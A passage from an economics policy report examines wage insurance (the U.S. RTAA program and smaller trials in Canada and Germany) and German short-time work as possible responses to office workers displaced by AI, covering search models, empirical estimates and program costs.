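RTAA paid half the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Until 2011 the limits were $12,000 and $55,000. It covered people aged 50 or over whose layoff the Labor Department had certified, and the new job had to be with a different employer. The job also had to be full-time, although people enrolled in approved training could work as little as 20 hours a week, according to California's Employment Development Department.

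The State of Connecticut told applicants that the two years started on the first day of the new job or when unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. The claims processor who went from $50,000 to $40,000 after six months would have drawn $5,000 a year for two years, the maximum. If she had searched for 18 months, the two years would have started a year before she found work, and she would have collected only $5,000. According to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *Wage subsidies for older TAA-certified workers*, RTAA had no deadline for finding a job. That was an improvement on the pilot, which gave workers 26 weeks, but a long search still reduced what they could collect.

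Retraining could also use up a worker's wage insurance, because any income support she had drawn under TAA reduced it dollar for dollar. In an example from Virginia Works' *Quick Overview Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA)* (2024), a worker who qualified for $10,000 had already received 20 payments of $378 while in school, so she could get at most $2,440. A worker who took a course that didn't help her and then accepted a lower wage could therefore lose most of the benefit.

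State agencies calculated the gap from hourly wages, excluding overtime, bonuses and severance pay, so workers couldn't raise the payment by working extra hours before the layoff. The agencies usually deposited the money directly into the worker's bank account, and employers generally didn't know who was getting it. This matters for the evidence below because an employer who knew an applicant would get the subsidy could have offered lower pay.

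Private insurers sell almost no wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues suggest that the people most eager to buy it would be those who suspected they were about to lose their jobs, which would make policies too expensive for everyone else.

### Why the payment shortens a job search

Wage insurance changes what each job offer is worth to the worker. If $w_0$ is the old wage, $w$ the wage on offer and $\varphi$ the share of the gap that the government covers, then the subsidized wage is

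$$\tilde{w}(w) = \begin{cases} w + \varphi\,(w_0 - w) & \text{if } w < w_0 \\ w & \text{if } w \ge w_0 \end{cases}$$

Under RTAA, $\varphi$ was 0.5, so an offer of $40,000 was worth $45,000 to the claims processor while the payments lasted.

Suppose she has that offer and thinks she might find a job at $46,000 if she waits. Without insurance, the later job would pay her $6,000 a year more. With insurance, she would receive $45,000 a year in the first job and $48,000 in the second, a difference of only $3,000. Each month of waiting also costs her more, because she gives up the subsidy as well as the wage. She is therefore more likely to take the $40,000 job.

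Hyman and colleagues put this in a standard model of job search. A job seeker has a lowest wage she will accept, $\underline{w}$, which economists call the reservation wage. At that wage, the cost of turning the job down equals the benefit of continuing to look:

$$\tilde{w}(\underline{w}) - b + c(\lambda) = \lambda \beta \int_{\underline{w}}^{\infty} \left[ V(w) - V(\underline{w}) \right] dF(w)$$

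The left side is the subsidized wage she would give up, minus the unemployment payment $b$ she keeps, plus the cost $c(\lambda)$ of her search effort. On the right, $\lambda$ is her chance of getting an offer in the next period, $\beta$ is how much she values the future relative to the present, $F$ is the distribution of wage offers, and $V(w)$ is the lifetime value of a job paying $w$. For any wage below her old one, insurance raises the left side. It also lowers the right side, because it brings the values of good and bad jobs closer together, so the two sides balance at a lower wage.

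Wage insurance also gives unemployed workers more reason to search. Unemployment benefits come to about $20,000 a year, so a $40,000 job pays $20,000 more, or $25,000 more with the subsidy. The subsidy also makes unemployment a little more attractive, since they may get a subsidized job later, but Hyman and colleagues prove that in their model the first effect is larger, so search effort rises.

Workers who accept lower wages might end up in worse jobs and stay in them after the payments stop. But wage offers also tend to fall the longer a person is out of work, so someone who goes back to work sooner might do better. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so that has to be measured.

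### What happened at age 50

Hyman and colleagues linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for 24 states and the District of Columbia. Their sample has 76,500 workers who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms between 2009 and 2013. The Labor Department certified the layoffs of 28,000 of them and denied the petitions covering the rest. The researchers kept only people who had worked steadily two years before the layoff and then spent at least one full quarter without pay.

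Their cutoff comparison takes the jump in outcomes at age 50 among certified workers and subtracts the jump among denied workers, who could not get wage insurance. RTAA eligibility depended on a worker's age at reemployment, so someone laid off at 49 could become eligible while looking for work. The main estimates exclude workers up to 18 months short of 50, who were partly eligible.

The table shows both jumps for the eighth quarter after the layoff. Earnings are a percentage of the worker's old pay and are zero for people without a job.

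| Two years after layoff | Jump at 50, certified workers | Jump at 50, denied workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings relative to old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

By this method, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect then shrank and had disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 (26.6 percent) more than workers just too young for the program, who earned $68,630. These earnings exclude the wage insurance payments.

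About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from additional time in work, the same share Hyman found for retraining. The rest came from higher pay among people with jobs, mainly in the fourth year. Eligible workers' first spell without a job was one quarter shorter, against an average of nearly six quarters, though the margin of error runs from about three weeks to five months. Including later spells, they spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work over four years.

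Eligible workers' new jobs were about as good as those of ineligible workers. They earned $338 more in their first full quarter back at work, compared with $7,929 for ineligible workers, but that difference could easily be chance. Their employers were of similar size and age and were in industries that pay about the same. The researchers can rule out that eligibility led workers to employers whose typical pay was more than 3 percent lower. Eligible workers probably lowered the wage they would accept, but they also avoided some of the fall in wage offers that comes with a long search, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

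Supporters of wage insurance expected workers to use the subsidy to get a start in a growing industry, learn on the job and move up. But about 63 percent of the ineligible workers who found jobs had switched industry within three years, and eligibility didn't change that share or make workers more likely to take a job in another county. Hyman and colleagues point out that 50 is late in a career to start again, and younger workers might respond differently.

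### How much depends on the denied workers

About half of the effect in the table comes from the denied workers. Over the full four years, according to Hyman and colleagues, certified workers just over 50 did about $10,000 better than those just under 50, while denied workers just over 50 did about $14,000 worse. (These add up to more than $18,260, probably because the researchers chose the age range separately for each estimate.) If the denied workers are not a fair comparison, a better estimate of the gain is nearer $10,000.

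The researchers attribute the fall to easier access to disability benefits from age 50. If they are right, certified workers over 50 would have done just as badly without wage insurance, so their own jump understates the insurance's effect.

The fall implies that a single rule change left about one in 13 denied workers just over 50 out of work two years later. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that this is relatively large, and cite evidence that people who lose their jobs to trade are especially likely to go on disability. They can't check directly whether disability explains the fall, because their earnings records don't show who received benefits. They do rule out food stamp work requirements, which also end at 50, because governments had suspended them for 95 percent of the period.

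The best check by Hyman and colleagues uses age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance rules stay the same. If the disability explanation is right, certified workers should do worse just after 55. The researchers found that certified workers' employment and earnings did fall sharply at 55, by about as much as denied workers' did at 50. When they subtracted the change among denied workers at 55, the remaining difference was slightly negative and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

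This check also helps answer the objection that TAA's training and extended income support, which denied workers didn't get, might have kept certified workers off disability. If so, the denied workers' fall would overstate what would have happened to certified workers. But the certified workers who did worse at 55 did so despite having these benefits. The test can't prove that the two groups would have reacted equally at 50, but it makes the disability explanation much more believable.

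Schooling is a smaller concern. Among certified workers, those just over 50 were nearly 8 percentage points less likely than those just under 50 to have stopped at a high school diploma, so they may have had slightly better prospects. Subtracting the same gap among denied workers reduces the difference to about 5 points. The groups' earlier pay was almost identical, and the results hold up after adjusting for differences in background.

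### Which firms the estimate describes

In a survey of people eligible for TAA, only 53 percent knew about RTAA, its wage insurance program. Because an offer can't affect people who don't know about it, Hyman and colleagues focused on layoffs where take-up was likely to be high. They trained a machine learning model on records from 2005 to 2011 to predict which petitions would have high take-up, using features such as state, industry and county population density. The main sample contains about half of the certified petitions.

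"High" here means that at least 2 percent of the workers on a petition received wage insurance. That percentage understates take-up among workers who could use the insurance, because the petitions overcounted eligible workers by a factor of two or three and included people under 50. Even so, only 13 percent of the petitions in the training records reached 2 percent.

The estimated four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 and generally rose as the sample was limited to firms with higher predicted take-up. The gain for all certified workers is therefore probably closer to $12,000. Denied workers could not be selected in the same way because their firms had no take-up rate to predict, so the two groups come from somewhat different kinds of firms.

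The $18,260 gain is also large for a program that few people used. If only the 53 percent who knew about it changed their behavior, they gained about $34,000 each over four years, half of what an ineligible worker earned in that time. The average recipient got $5,600 in payments. More people at the firms in the sample may have known about the program, but the size of the gain is another reason to lean toward the lower estimates.

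Certified workers under 50 could still take TAA training, and people in training often don't work, so some of the older workers' lead may have come from skipping training. That is a real effect of offering wage insurance to people who could otherwise train, but it would be smaller in a program without training attached.

Hyman and colleagues reply that their search model can account for the results without including training. When they cut unemployment benefits in the model from ten quarters, roughly what TAA offered, to the ordinary two, the effect of wage insurance on time out of work fell by at most 6.7 percent. The model is rather weak evidence, though. It reproduces how long ineligible workers stayed out of work and what they earned afterwards, but it predicts that wage insurance shortens the search by 0.46 quarters, less than half the estimate from the data. The difference is within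 the margin of error, and training could still explain part of it.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found a smaller benefit. It compared 2,030 certified workers who had lost their jobs at ages 45 to 49 or 50 to 54. About 30 percent of the older group took wage insurance. The older group was more likely to be employed for the first three years. After that, employment was about the same in both groups, and the older workers earned slightly less relative to their old pay. The 2024 paper argues that this kind of comparison hides the benefit, because employment and earnings fall steadily with age and the older group would have done worse than the younger one anyway. This is a good reason to prefer the newer design, but the Virginia estimates were adjusted for age, so the effect of age may not explain the whole difference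 between the studies.

Given these problems, $10,000 to $12,000 over four years is a safer estimate than $18,260, and it would still be a good return on such a small payment.

### Why it paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues calculate the program's costs and savings per eligible worker, including those who received nothing. They estimate wage insurance payments at $2,970 per eligible worker, the average payment of $5,600 multiplied by the 53 percent who knew about the program. Administration adds $149, for a total of about $3,100.

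The government saves $10,818 per eligible worker. About $6,300 of this is unemployment benefits, because eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work and the average benefit was $5,031 a quarter. The remaining $4,500 or so is extra tax on higher earnings. Because the savings exceed the costs, the marginal value of public funds is infinite. The savings also exceed the costs when the estimate uses only the jump for certified workers and ignores denied workers.

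The cost estimate is cautious because it assumes that everyone who knew about the program collected a payment. Only about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance. At those rates, at most one eligible worker in eight would receive it, and the cost would be about $700 per eligible worker. The savings estimate also leaves out lower spending on training and disability benefits.

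The savings on unemployment benefits are the less certain part of the calculation. It counts a full quarter of benefits for every quarter of joblessness avoided, which is reasonable for TAA with its extended income support but not for ordinary benefits, which usually end after 26 weeks. A worker who returned to work after three months instead of 18 would save the government three months of ordinary benefits, not 15. Monroe also finds that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, which suggests that many jobless people aren't drawing benefits.

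If the effect were as large as the main estimate, the $4,500 in taxes alone would cover the $3,100 cost. A smaller effect would make that less certain, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect from AI.

### What happens if waiting doesn't lower wages

In the model, wage offers fall by about 2.4 percent for each quarter a person is out of work. The rate comes from earlier research, because people who are out of work for a long time differ from others in ways that make it hard to measure. With this decline, wage insurance shortens the job search by 0.46 quarters, or about six weeks. Without the decline, it shortens the search by 0.28 quarters, or less than four weeks, which is the 40 percent difference mentioned earlier.

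Job seekers get discouraged and search less as the offers they can expect get worse, because searching pays off less. Wage insurance partly offsets this decline because the subsidy grows as offers shrink, so people keep looking. If offers never get worse, there is no discouragement for the subsidy to offset.

If AI gradually makes an unemployed analyst's skills out of date, wage offers would fall with time out of work, perhaps faster than they did for factory workers, and wage insurance would do more good. If AI lowers every analyst's pay at once, the effect would be closer to the smaller one. If the effect were 40 percent smaller, the extra tax would be about $2,700 per eligible worker. That is slightly less than the $3,100, but even modest savings on unemployment benefits would cover the difference.

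### An analyst who goes from $95,000 to $60,000

A 52-year-old financial analyst who lost a $95,000 job to AI and found one paying $60,000 would have received nothing from RTAA, because her new salary was above the program's $50,000 limit. That limit was the same in 2024 as in 2011.

Lifting only the salary limit would help her very little. Wage insurance would pay half of her $35,000 annual loss, or $17,500 a year, so she would reach the $10,000 maximum in about seven months. Over two years she would recover 14 percent of her lost pay.

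| Worker and rules | Pay lost in two years | Wage insurance | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims processor, $50,000 to $40,000, RTAA's rules | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Analyst, $95,000 to $60,000, RTAA's rules | $70,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Analyst, no salary limit | $70,000 | $10,000 | 14% |
| Analyst, no salary limit and no maximum | $70,000 | $35,000 | 50% |

The $10,000 maximum also means that the analyst would receive the same $10,000 over two years from any job that paid her less than $85,000. Within that range, the payment would be a fixed bonus for going back to work and would no longer grow with her loss. Governments have tested such bonuses many times. Hyman and colleagues report that the bonuses had much smaller effects on employment than wage insurance, although they were also far smaller than a typical wage insurance payment. Only about 15 percent of recipients reached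 the maximum in the RTAA years, so the study mostly measured a payment that did grow with the loss.

Near the $50,000 salary limit, a lower-paying job can bring in more money. Over two years, the analyst would make $108,000 from a $49,000 job with wage insurance and $106,000 from a $53,000 job without it. Hyman and colleagues found no clustering of new salaries just below the limit, so this was apparently not a serious problem at the time. It could become one if many more people had old salaries well above the limit.

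Removing both limits would treat the analyst like the claims processor, but it would cost the government much more. If the offer got her back to work one quarter sooner, she would earn an extra $15,000. At the tax rates that Hyman and colleagues use, the government would collect about $4,000 of that and save up to $5,000 in benefits. It would get back at most about $9,000 on a payment of $35,000. RTAA paid for itself partly because its payments were small and few people claimed them. A version generous enough for professionals would probably have to be defended as insurance, which can be worth having even when it costs the government money.

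### Age, pay and education

The estimates describe people who lost their jobs at about 50. A 30-year-old has more years to benefit from a new skill, so a subsidy that draws her into the first available job instead of training might harm her more than it would an older worker. Hyman and colleagues think that younger workers might be more willing to use the subsidy to change industries, which would help if their old industry is shrinking. Nobody has tested either possibility in the United States, and smaller trials in Canada and Germany don't settle either question.

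Palagashvili noted in 2026 Senate testimony that the clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among younger people. Those who have never had a steady job have no earlier wage to insure. Wage insurance suits experienced office workers who have lost a well-paid job, but there is little sign yet that AI is displacing them in large numbers.

Differences in pay make it harder to apply these results to workers displaced by AI than differences in age do. Certified workers in the study had earned an average of $45,160 a year, about what many clerical workers earn, so the results apply much better to the claims processor than to the analyst. People with higher salaries often have savings that let them wait for a better offer, so a payment that replaces a small part of their loss would probably do less to hurry them back to work.

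Only 17 percent of the workers in the study had a college degree, compared with 28 percent of displaced workers nationally, and they had also been with their employers longer, about seven years compared with five. Hyman and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between education groups. This is mildly reassuring for applying the results to office workers, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect anything except a large difference, and the graduates in the sample had mostly worked for firms hurt by trade. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the researchers' own summary for the New York Fed, notes that the sample's older age, lower education and longer tenure all make losing a job especially costly. The typical office worker may therefore have less to gain from wage insurance.

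### Whether there is a lower-paid job to take

Wage insurance pays only people who find work, so it depends on employers hiring for at least some jobs. From 2009 to 2013, when unemployment was high, the program still got people back to work sooner. The effect was no different in counties with above-median unemployment than in the others. The slow hiring of late 2026 is therefore not enough by itself to prevent wage insurance from having this effect.

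The kind of job a worker moves into matters more. A factory worker laid off in 2011 could look for work in a warehouse or a hospital, where pay was lower but hiring was recovering. An office worker laid off now can do the same, and wage insurance would make up part of the drop in pay. But her easiest move is to another office job, and the study found no sign that the payments steer people toward growing industries. A government could end up subsidizing a claims processor's move to a customer service job that she then also loses to AI. She would be laid off a second time at 54, and any new claim would be based on the lower wage.

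Another concern is that almost all of the effect came from people who were back at work after a single quarter. Returning that quickly requires employers who are ready to hire at once, and an office worker who needs a certificate before she can start in health care can't do it. If she spends a year getting one, about six months of her two years of eligibility under RTAA would typically be gone when she starts the job, and the state would reduce her payments by any TAA income support she had drawn.

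Wage insurance would pay nothing to people who can't find another job. About one in five of the workers just too young for RTAA found no job within four years, and eligibility changed that share by less than a percentage point. Wage insurance sped up the return to work of people who would have found jobs anyway. If AI leaves more people unable to find any job, they would still need unemployment benefits or some other income.

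## Smaller wage insurance trials in Canada and Germany

RTAA is the only wage insurance program for which economists have found large gains. Canada and Germany also tried wage insurance, as did the United States before RTAA, but few workers used these programs and researchers found small effects or none. All three programs had rules that made it hard for workers to collect after a long job search.

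### Canada's Earnings Supplement Project

In the mid-1990s the Canadian government paid for a randomized trial called the Earnings Supplement Project (ESP). *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010) describes its rules and results. Voyer was president of the Social Research and Demonstration Corporation (SRDC), which ran the trial.

SRDC enrolled 8,144 people in five cities who had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous work and were claiming unemployment benefits. SRDC offered half of them, chosen by lottery, 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay, up to $250 a week. (Amounts for Canada are in Canadian dollars.) To qualify, they had to find a job of at least 30 hours a week within 26 weeks of the offer. Payments stopped two years after the offer, so someone who took a job after 20 weeks could collect for at most 84 weeks.

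SRDC also counted old pay only up to the ceiling on insurable earnings, which was about $40,000 when Voyer spoke in 2010. With a ceiling at that level, the claims processor whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received nothing.

About six in ten people who got the offer missed the 26-week deadline. Roughly three in ten found a lower-paid full-time job in time, and two in ten collected payments. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001), drawing on a follow-up survey cited by Hyman and colleagues, concluded that the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work soon enough. Those who collected received an average of $8,705 over 64 weeks, or $136 a week, which implies that their new jobs paid roughly $9,400 a year less than their old ones. When the two years ended, 44 percent of them were still drawing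 payments.

The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within the 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. Fifteen months after the lottery, however, people with the offer were earning 4.6 percent less on average than the control group. Voyer suggests that the supplement may have led a few of them to take worse-paid jobs than they would otherwise have found. But a few people are unlikely to account for the whole difference. If it came entirely from the two in ten who collected the supplement, they would have been earning about 23 percent less than otherwise, so chance may explain part of it.

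Over those 15 months the government spent $1,340 per person offered the supplement, but their average income rose by only $569 because they earned less from work. The government saved almost nothing on unemployment benefits, which changed by 0.2 weeks per person. This matters for judging RTAA, because savings on benefits made up more than half of its estimated budget gain. Hyman and colleagues inferred those savings from time out of work, while the Canadian researchers measured benefits directly.

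SRDC also held focus groups halfway through the 26 weeks. Participants said the offer had not made them search harder or start sooner, but had led them to consider entry-level jobs in their own field or others. Almost all ruled out moving. In the search model from the previous section, wage insurance lowers the wage people will accept and makes them search harder. The focus groups support only the first effect.

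### Germany's prior approval rule

Germany's scheme, the Entgeltsicherung ("pay protection"), ran from 2003 to 2011 for unemployed people aged 50 and over. In its last years, it paid half the gap between their old and new take-home pay in the first year of a new job and 30 percent in the second.

*Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2016) gives the example of a single person whose monthly pay before tax falls from €4,000 to €3,500. Lower taxes and social contributions absorb more than half of that loss, so take-home pay falls only from €2,313 to €2,090. The scheme pays €111 a month, or 22 percent of the loss in gross pay, whereas RTAA covered 50 percent.

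The worker had to apply before starting the new job. Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues (2006) visited ten employment offices for *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der „Entgeltsicherung“* and found that many people applied too late. They typically found a job on their own, sometimes only days before it started, and then asked about the subsidy. An informal request would have been enough, but many didn't know that. Some offices paid late applicants anyway to avoid hardship. Others refused, reasoning that the person had evidently taken the job without the subsidy.

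That reasoning would have disqualified most recipients. In a telephone survey of 300 of them, only 8 percent said they would not have taken the job without the subsidy, while 26 percent said they would have taken it regardless. The remaining 65 percent said the subsidy made the decision easier but was not decisive. Prior approval therefore excluded people but did little to reduce the windfall effect.

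The German scheme also set an implicit deadline, because applicants originally needed at least 180 days of unemployment benefits left. From February 2006, people under 55 could draw benefits for at most 12 months, so they had about 26 weeks to find work, the same as in Canada. The average recipient had already been out of work for 166 days. Almost half of those surveyed had at first refused to consider lower pay and changed their minds only after their search failed, by which time many others like them would have missed the deadline. The government later cut the requirement to 120 days.

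Caseworkers rarely promoted the scheme, and hardly any could calculate the payment without help. In 2004 it covered only about 1 percent of new jobs taken by people aged 50 to 64. Brussig and colleagues compared unemployed people aged 50 and 51 with those aged 48 and 49, before and after the scheme began, and found no measurable effect on employment. With so few recipients, even a large benefit to each would have been hard to detect.

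### What a brochure changed

Van den Berg and colleagues tested whether use of the scheme was low because eligible people didn't know about it. Around October 1, 2011, they sent a brochure describing it to 2,600 randomly chosen eligible men. Awareness rose by about 20 percentage points from roughly two-thirds, but use rose by only 2 to 3 points among men in their fifties and not at all among older men.

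The scheme closed at the end of that year, so the men had three months to find and accept a job. Most didn't find one, as the shares below show.

| By the end of 2011 | Brochure | No brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–54, took a new job | 18% | 23% |
| Aged 50–54, used the scheme | 7% | 5% |
| Aged 55–59, took a new job | 11% | 8% |
| Aged 55–59, used the scheme | 5% | 2% |

Among men who took a job, roughly 40 percent of those with the brochure used the scheme, compared with about a quarter of the others. The comparison is rough because the brochure group included more men from large layoffs, who found work more easily, but it still suggests that information mattered a good deal to men who had a job to go to.

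The effects on employment are harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between the groups, van den Berg and colleagues found that the brochure lowered the share of men aged 50 to 54 who had found a job by the end of 2011 by 5 percentage points. They conclude that these men became choosier and that the extra payments were pure windfall. Among men aged 55 to 59, the brochure raised the share who had found a job by the end of 2012 by 4 percentage points. This gain is hard to attribute to wage insurance, because employment did not clearly rise while the scheme was open, and anyone who found work after it closed could not have received the subsidy.

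The trial was also too weak to rule out a large benefit. If knowing about the scheme raised a man's chance of finding a job by 15 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 3 points, because the brochure informed one man in five. The margin of error for men in their fifties was about 4 points.

### The first American version

The American pilot that preceded RTAA also gave workers 26 weeks to find a job. In 2004, officials in every state GAO visited said workers were interested in wage insurance or were likely to be. Three years later, few workers had used it, and GAO named the deadline as the major reason. According to Hyman and colleagues, observers also blamed low awareness and the requirement that workers choose between wage insurance and TAA's training with extended income support.

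Use increased markedly after Congress dropped the deadline in 2009. Congress changed other rules at the same time, and the Great Recession had greatly increased the number of people certified for TAA, so the effect of dropping the deadline is unclear. There is also no good estimate of how the pilot affected the people who used it. Schochet and colleagues tried to estimate this, but seriously doubted that their comparison group was similar enough to those people.

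### Did the rules hide a large effect?

Hyman and colleagues think that barriers to participation help explain the small effects in Canada and Germany. Over 40 percent of the eligible RTAA workers who found a new job took longer than 26 weeks, and about one in five workers of that age found no job within four years. If both figures apply to the whole group, fewer than half would have met a 26-week deadline, not far from the four in ten who met it in Canada. (The RTAA sample leaves out people who found work almost immediately, so the true American share would be somewhat higher.)

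Deadlines therefore explain much of the low use, but not why the Canadian offer did so little while it was open. For 26 weeks, everyone in the program group could earn a supplement more generous than RTAA's. SRDC had told all of them about it, while only about half of eligible American workers had heard of RTAA. Yet the Canadian offer raised full-time employment by just 4.4 points, whereas RTAA raised employment by 8 to 17 points. Almost all of RTAA's effect came from people who were back at work after one quarter, so a 26-week deadline would not have excluded them.

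The Canadian trial was probably large enough to detect an employment effect as big as RTAA's, though Hyman and colleagues also point to its small sample. With about 4,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the employment effect would be around 2 percentage points.

Part of the gap probably arises because the main American estimate is likely too high. The alternatives to wage insurance also differed. TAA offered long income support during training, while Canadians had only ordinary unemployment benefits, although this difference has little effect in Hyman and colleagues' search model. A program for office workers added to ordinary unemployment insurance would be closer to the Canadian case, and a government planning one should expect a gain of a few points.

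### Why a larger supplement worked for welfare recipients

Another Canadian experiment from the 1990s, the Self-Sufficiency Project, had much larger effects. It offered a supplement to single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year if they left welfare for full-time work. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project* (2022), parents had a year to find the job and could collect the supplement for up to three years.

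Like RTAA, the project paid half of an earnings gap, but it measured the gap from a fixed benchmark instead of the worker's old wage.

The offer raised full-time employment by as much as 15 percentage points, doubling the share of recipients who worked full time (SRDC 2022). The effect fell to zero after the payments ended. Greenwood (2000) notes that the Self-Sufficiency Project may have added little to net government spending, while ESP, the other Canadian experiment, had only a small, short-lived effect on displaced workers.

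The project also had a deadline, though it was twice as long, so a deadline alone doesn't prevent a large effect. The size of the incentive is a more likely explanation. The supplement could double a parent's income from a minimum-wage job, whereas RTAA would have raised the claims processor's $40,000 pay by an eighth. The offer also had more room to raise employment among the parents, since only about 15 percent would have been working full time without it, while most displaced workers eventually find a job anyway.

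A fixed benchmark would also cover people who have no old wage to insure. With a benchmark of $50,000, a new graduate who could find only a $30,000 job would receive half the gap, or $10,000 a year. But the Canadian results suggest that some of the people it drew into work would leave when the payments stopped. Help with finding and keeping a job may have longer-lasting effects. Bobonis, Bonikowska and colleagues (2022) found that adding such help to the supplement for up to three years raised participants' annual earnings by 20 to 27 percent in the long run.

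### Deadlines when an occupation is shrinking

A deadline excludes more people as jobs become harder to find. If a fraction $h$ of job seekers find work each month, the share who find it within six months is

$$1 - (1 - h)^6$$

In Germany in April 2015, 9 percent of unemployed people aged 25 to 54 left unemployment in a month, compared with 4 percent of those aged 55 and over. If those rates held steady and everyone who left unemployment found a job, 43 percent of the younger group and 22 percent of the older group would find work within a 26-week deadline. If AI slowed hiring in an occupation by the same amount, a program with that deadline would help about half as many people, so it would spend less per displaced worker as their need grew.

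The claims processor might spend two months applying to other insurers, then take a year to qualify as a medical assistant. She would miss the deadline in Canada and in the American pilot, and under RTAA her benefit period would already have begun when she started work. A program for people leaving a shrinking occupation should start the benefit period on the first day of the new job and accept applications for some months after that.

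In Germany, if a worker took a lower-paid job and lost it within two years, the lower pay did not reduce her unemployment benefits. This rule is worth copying because many of the office jobs open to the claims processor are also exposed to AI, and the rule would make it less risky for her to accept one.

Voyer points out that deadlines also save money, because they reduce payments to people who would have gone back to work anyway. Offering the supplement only after a long search would save money too, but wage offers may have fallen by then. Voyer thinks governments should not expect a supplement to do much to speed up the return to work. He is more hopeful about using one to compensate displaced workers for their losses, and suggests reducing the payments gradually so that income doesn't drop suddenly when they end.

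Compensation is the better reason to offer wage insurance to office workers displaced by AI, but offering it for that reason would cost more. In Canada, two in ten people offered the supplement collected it, and they received an average of $8,705, or about $1,740 per person offered. If dropping the deadline doubled the number who collected, the cost would be about $3,500 per person offered, and the Canadian results suggest that savings on unemployment benefits would cover very little of it.

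## Short-time work in temporary and permanent downturns

Wage insurance and retraining help workers after they lose their jobs. Short-time work tries to save the job by cutting the worker's hours until the work returns. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, was the first. Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, reports that roughly 6 million of Germany's 33 million eligible employees were on short-time work at the peak of the pandemic's first wave. The United States relied mainly on higher unemployment benefits, along with the Paycheck Protection Program's loans to small firms, and its unemployment rate rose to nearly 15 percent.

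### How Kurzarbeit works

Kurzarbeit normally replaces 60 percent of the net pay a worker loses, or 67 percent if she has children, according to *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2024). If shorter hours cut a childless machinist's monthly take-home pay from €2,000 to €1,200, she gets back €480 of the lost €800, for a total of €1,680.

To join the scheme, a firm has to show the Federal Employment Agency that its loss of work is temporary and comes from economic conditions or an unavoidable event. It must first have tried milder measures, such as using up the overtime hours that staff have saved. At least a third of its employees must each be losing at least 10 percent of their hours, although the government lowered the threshold to a tenth of employees during the pandemic.

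The firm then decides each month whose hours to cut and by how much. It pays the benefit along with the wages and claims the money back. If staff have elected a works council, it has a legal say in how the firm uses the scheme. Payments stay provisional until the agency checks, at the end, that the firm met all the conditions. People in very small part-time jobs, who don't pay full social insurance contributions, can't take part.

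The usual limit is 12 months, but the government can extend it without passing a new law. It allowed up to 24 months in 2009 and up to 28 in the pandemic. In both crises it also took over social insurance contributions for the lost hours, which employers otherwise have to pay.

### Why firms keep workers they don't need

Suppose a machine builder's orders collapse, and replacing one of its machinists later would cost €20,000 in recruitment and training. Under Kurzarbeit, keeping her on short hours costs the firm €1,000 a month after the state's contribution, so it saves money by keeping her if orders return within 20 months. If the firm instead had to pay for all of her idle hours, at €2,000 a month, it would keep her only if it expected orders back within 10 months. Economists call keeping underused workers through a slump labor hoarding, and the subsidy makes firms willing to do it for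 longer.

In practice, nobody tells the firm when orders will return. Suppose the chance that they return in any given month is $p$. Each month the firm then spends €1,000 for a chance $p$ of avoiding a €20,000 cost, which is worthwhile if

$$p \times 20{,}000 > 1{,}000, \quad \text{or } p > 5\%$$

Without the subsidy, the monthly cost is €2,000 and $p$ has to be above 10 percent. The subsidy changes the firm's decision only when $p$ is between the two thresholds.

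| Chance that orders return in a given month | Average wait | Cost of waiting without subsidy | Cost of waiting with subsidy | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | €10,000 | €5,000 | Keeps her either way |
| 8% | 12.5 months | €25,000 | €12,500 | Keeps her only with the subsidy |
| 2% | 50 months | €100,000 | €50,000 | Lays her off either way |
| 0% | No end | No limit | No limit | Lays her off either way |

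In the top row, the whole subsidy is a windfall. In a permanent downturn the chance of recovery is zero, and a firm that knew this would lay the machinist off at once. But firms usually don't know, and a subsidy makes it cheaper for them to keep the machinist in the hope that business will recover.

The calculation leaves out cash. A firm that can't borrow may have to lay off a machinist it expects to need again in five months, because it can't pay her until then and wages are hard to cut quickly. Preventing such layoffs is the main argument for short-time work in economic theory, since they leave the firm, the worker and the state all worse off. However, Kagerl found that German firms surveyed about why they used the scheme rated keeping staff who would be hard to replace even more highly than financial relief.

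A firm also gains little by hoarding a worker who is likely to quit, so it has good reason to put its most loyal staff on the scheme. The state is then more likely to pay for jobs that would have survived anyway.

### Jobs saved in the financial crisis

Firms that apply for short-time work are usually in trouble, so a simple comparison with other firms would make the scheme look harmful. Kagerl summarizes three studies of the financial crisis that used better comparisons, and all three found that short-time work saved jobs.

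In Switzerland, Kopp and Siegenthaler compared firms whose applications officials had approved with firms they had turned down. In France, Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux used the fact that some regions approved more applications than others, much as Hyman used differences between lenient and strict investigators to evaluate TAA. The French gains were concentrated at firms whose revenue had fallen sharply, and much of the money that went to other firms was windfall.

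Giupponi and Landais studied Italy, where eligibility rules let only some firms use short-time work. The subsidy raised employment substantially, but the gain vanished soon after payments ended. Less productive firms were more likely to use the scheme. Giupponi and Landais warn that when a crisis persists, short-time work can do harm by keeping workers from moving to better firms.

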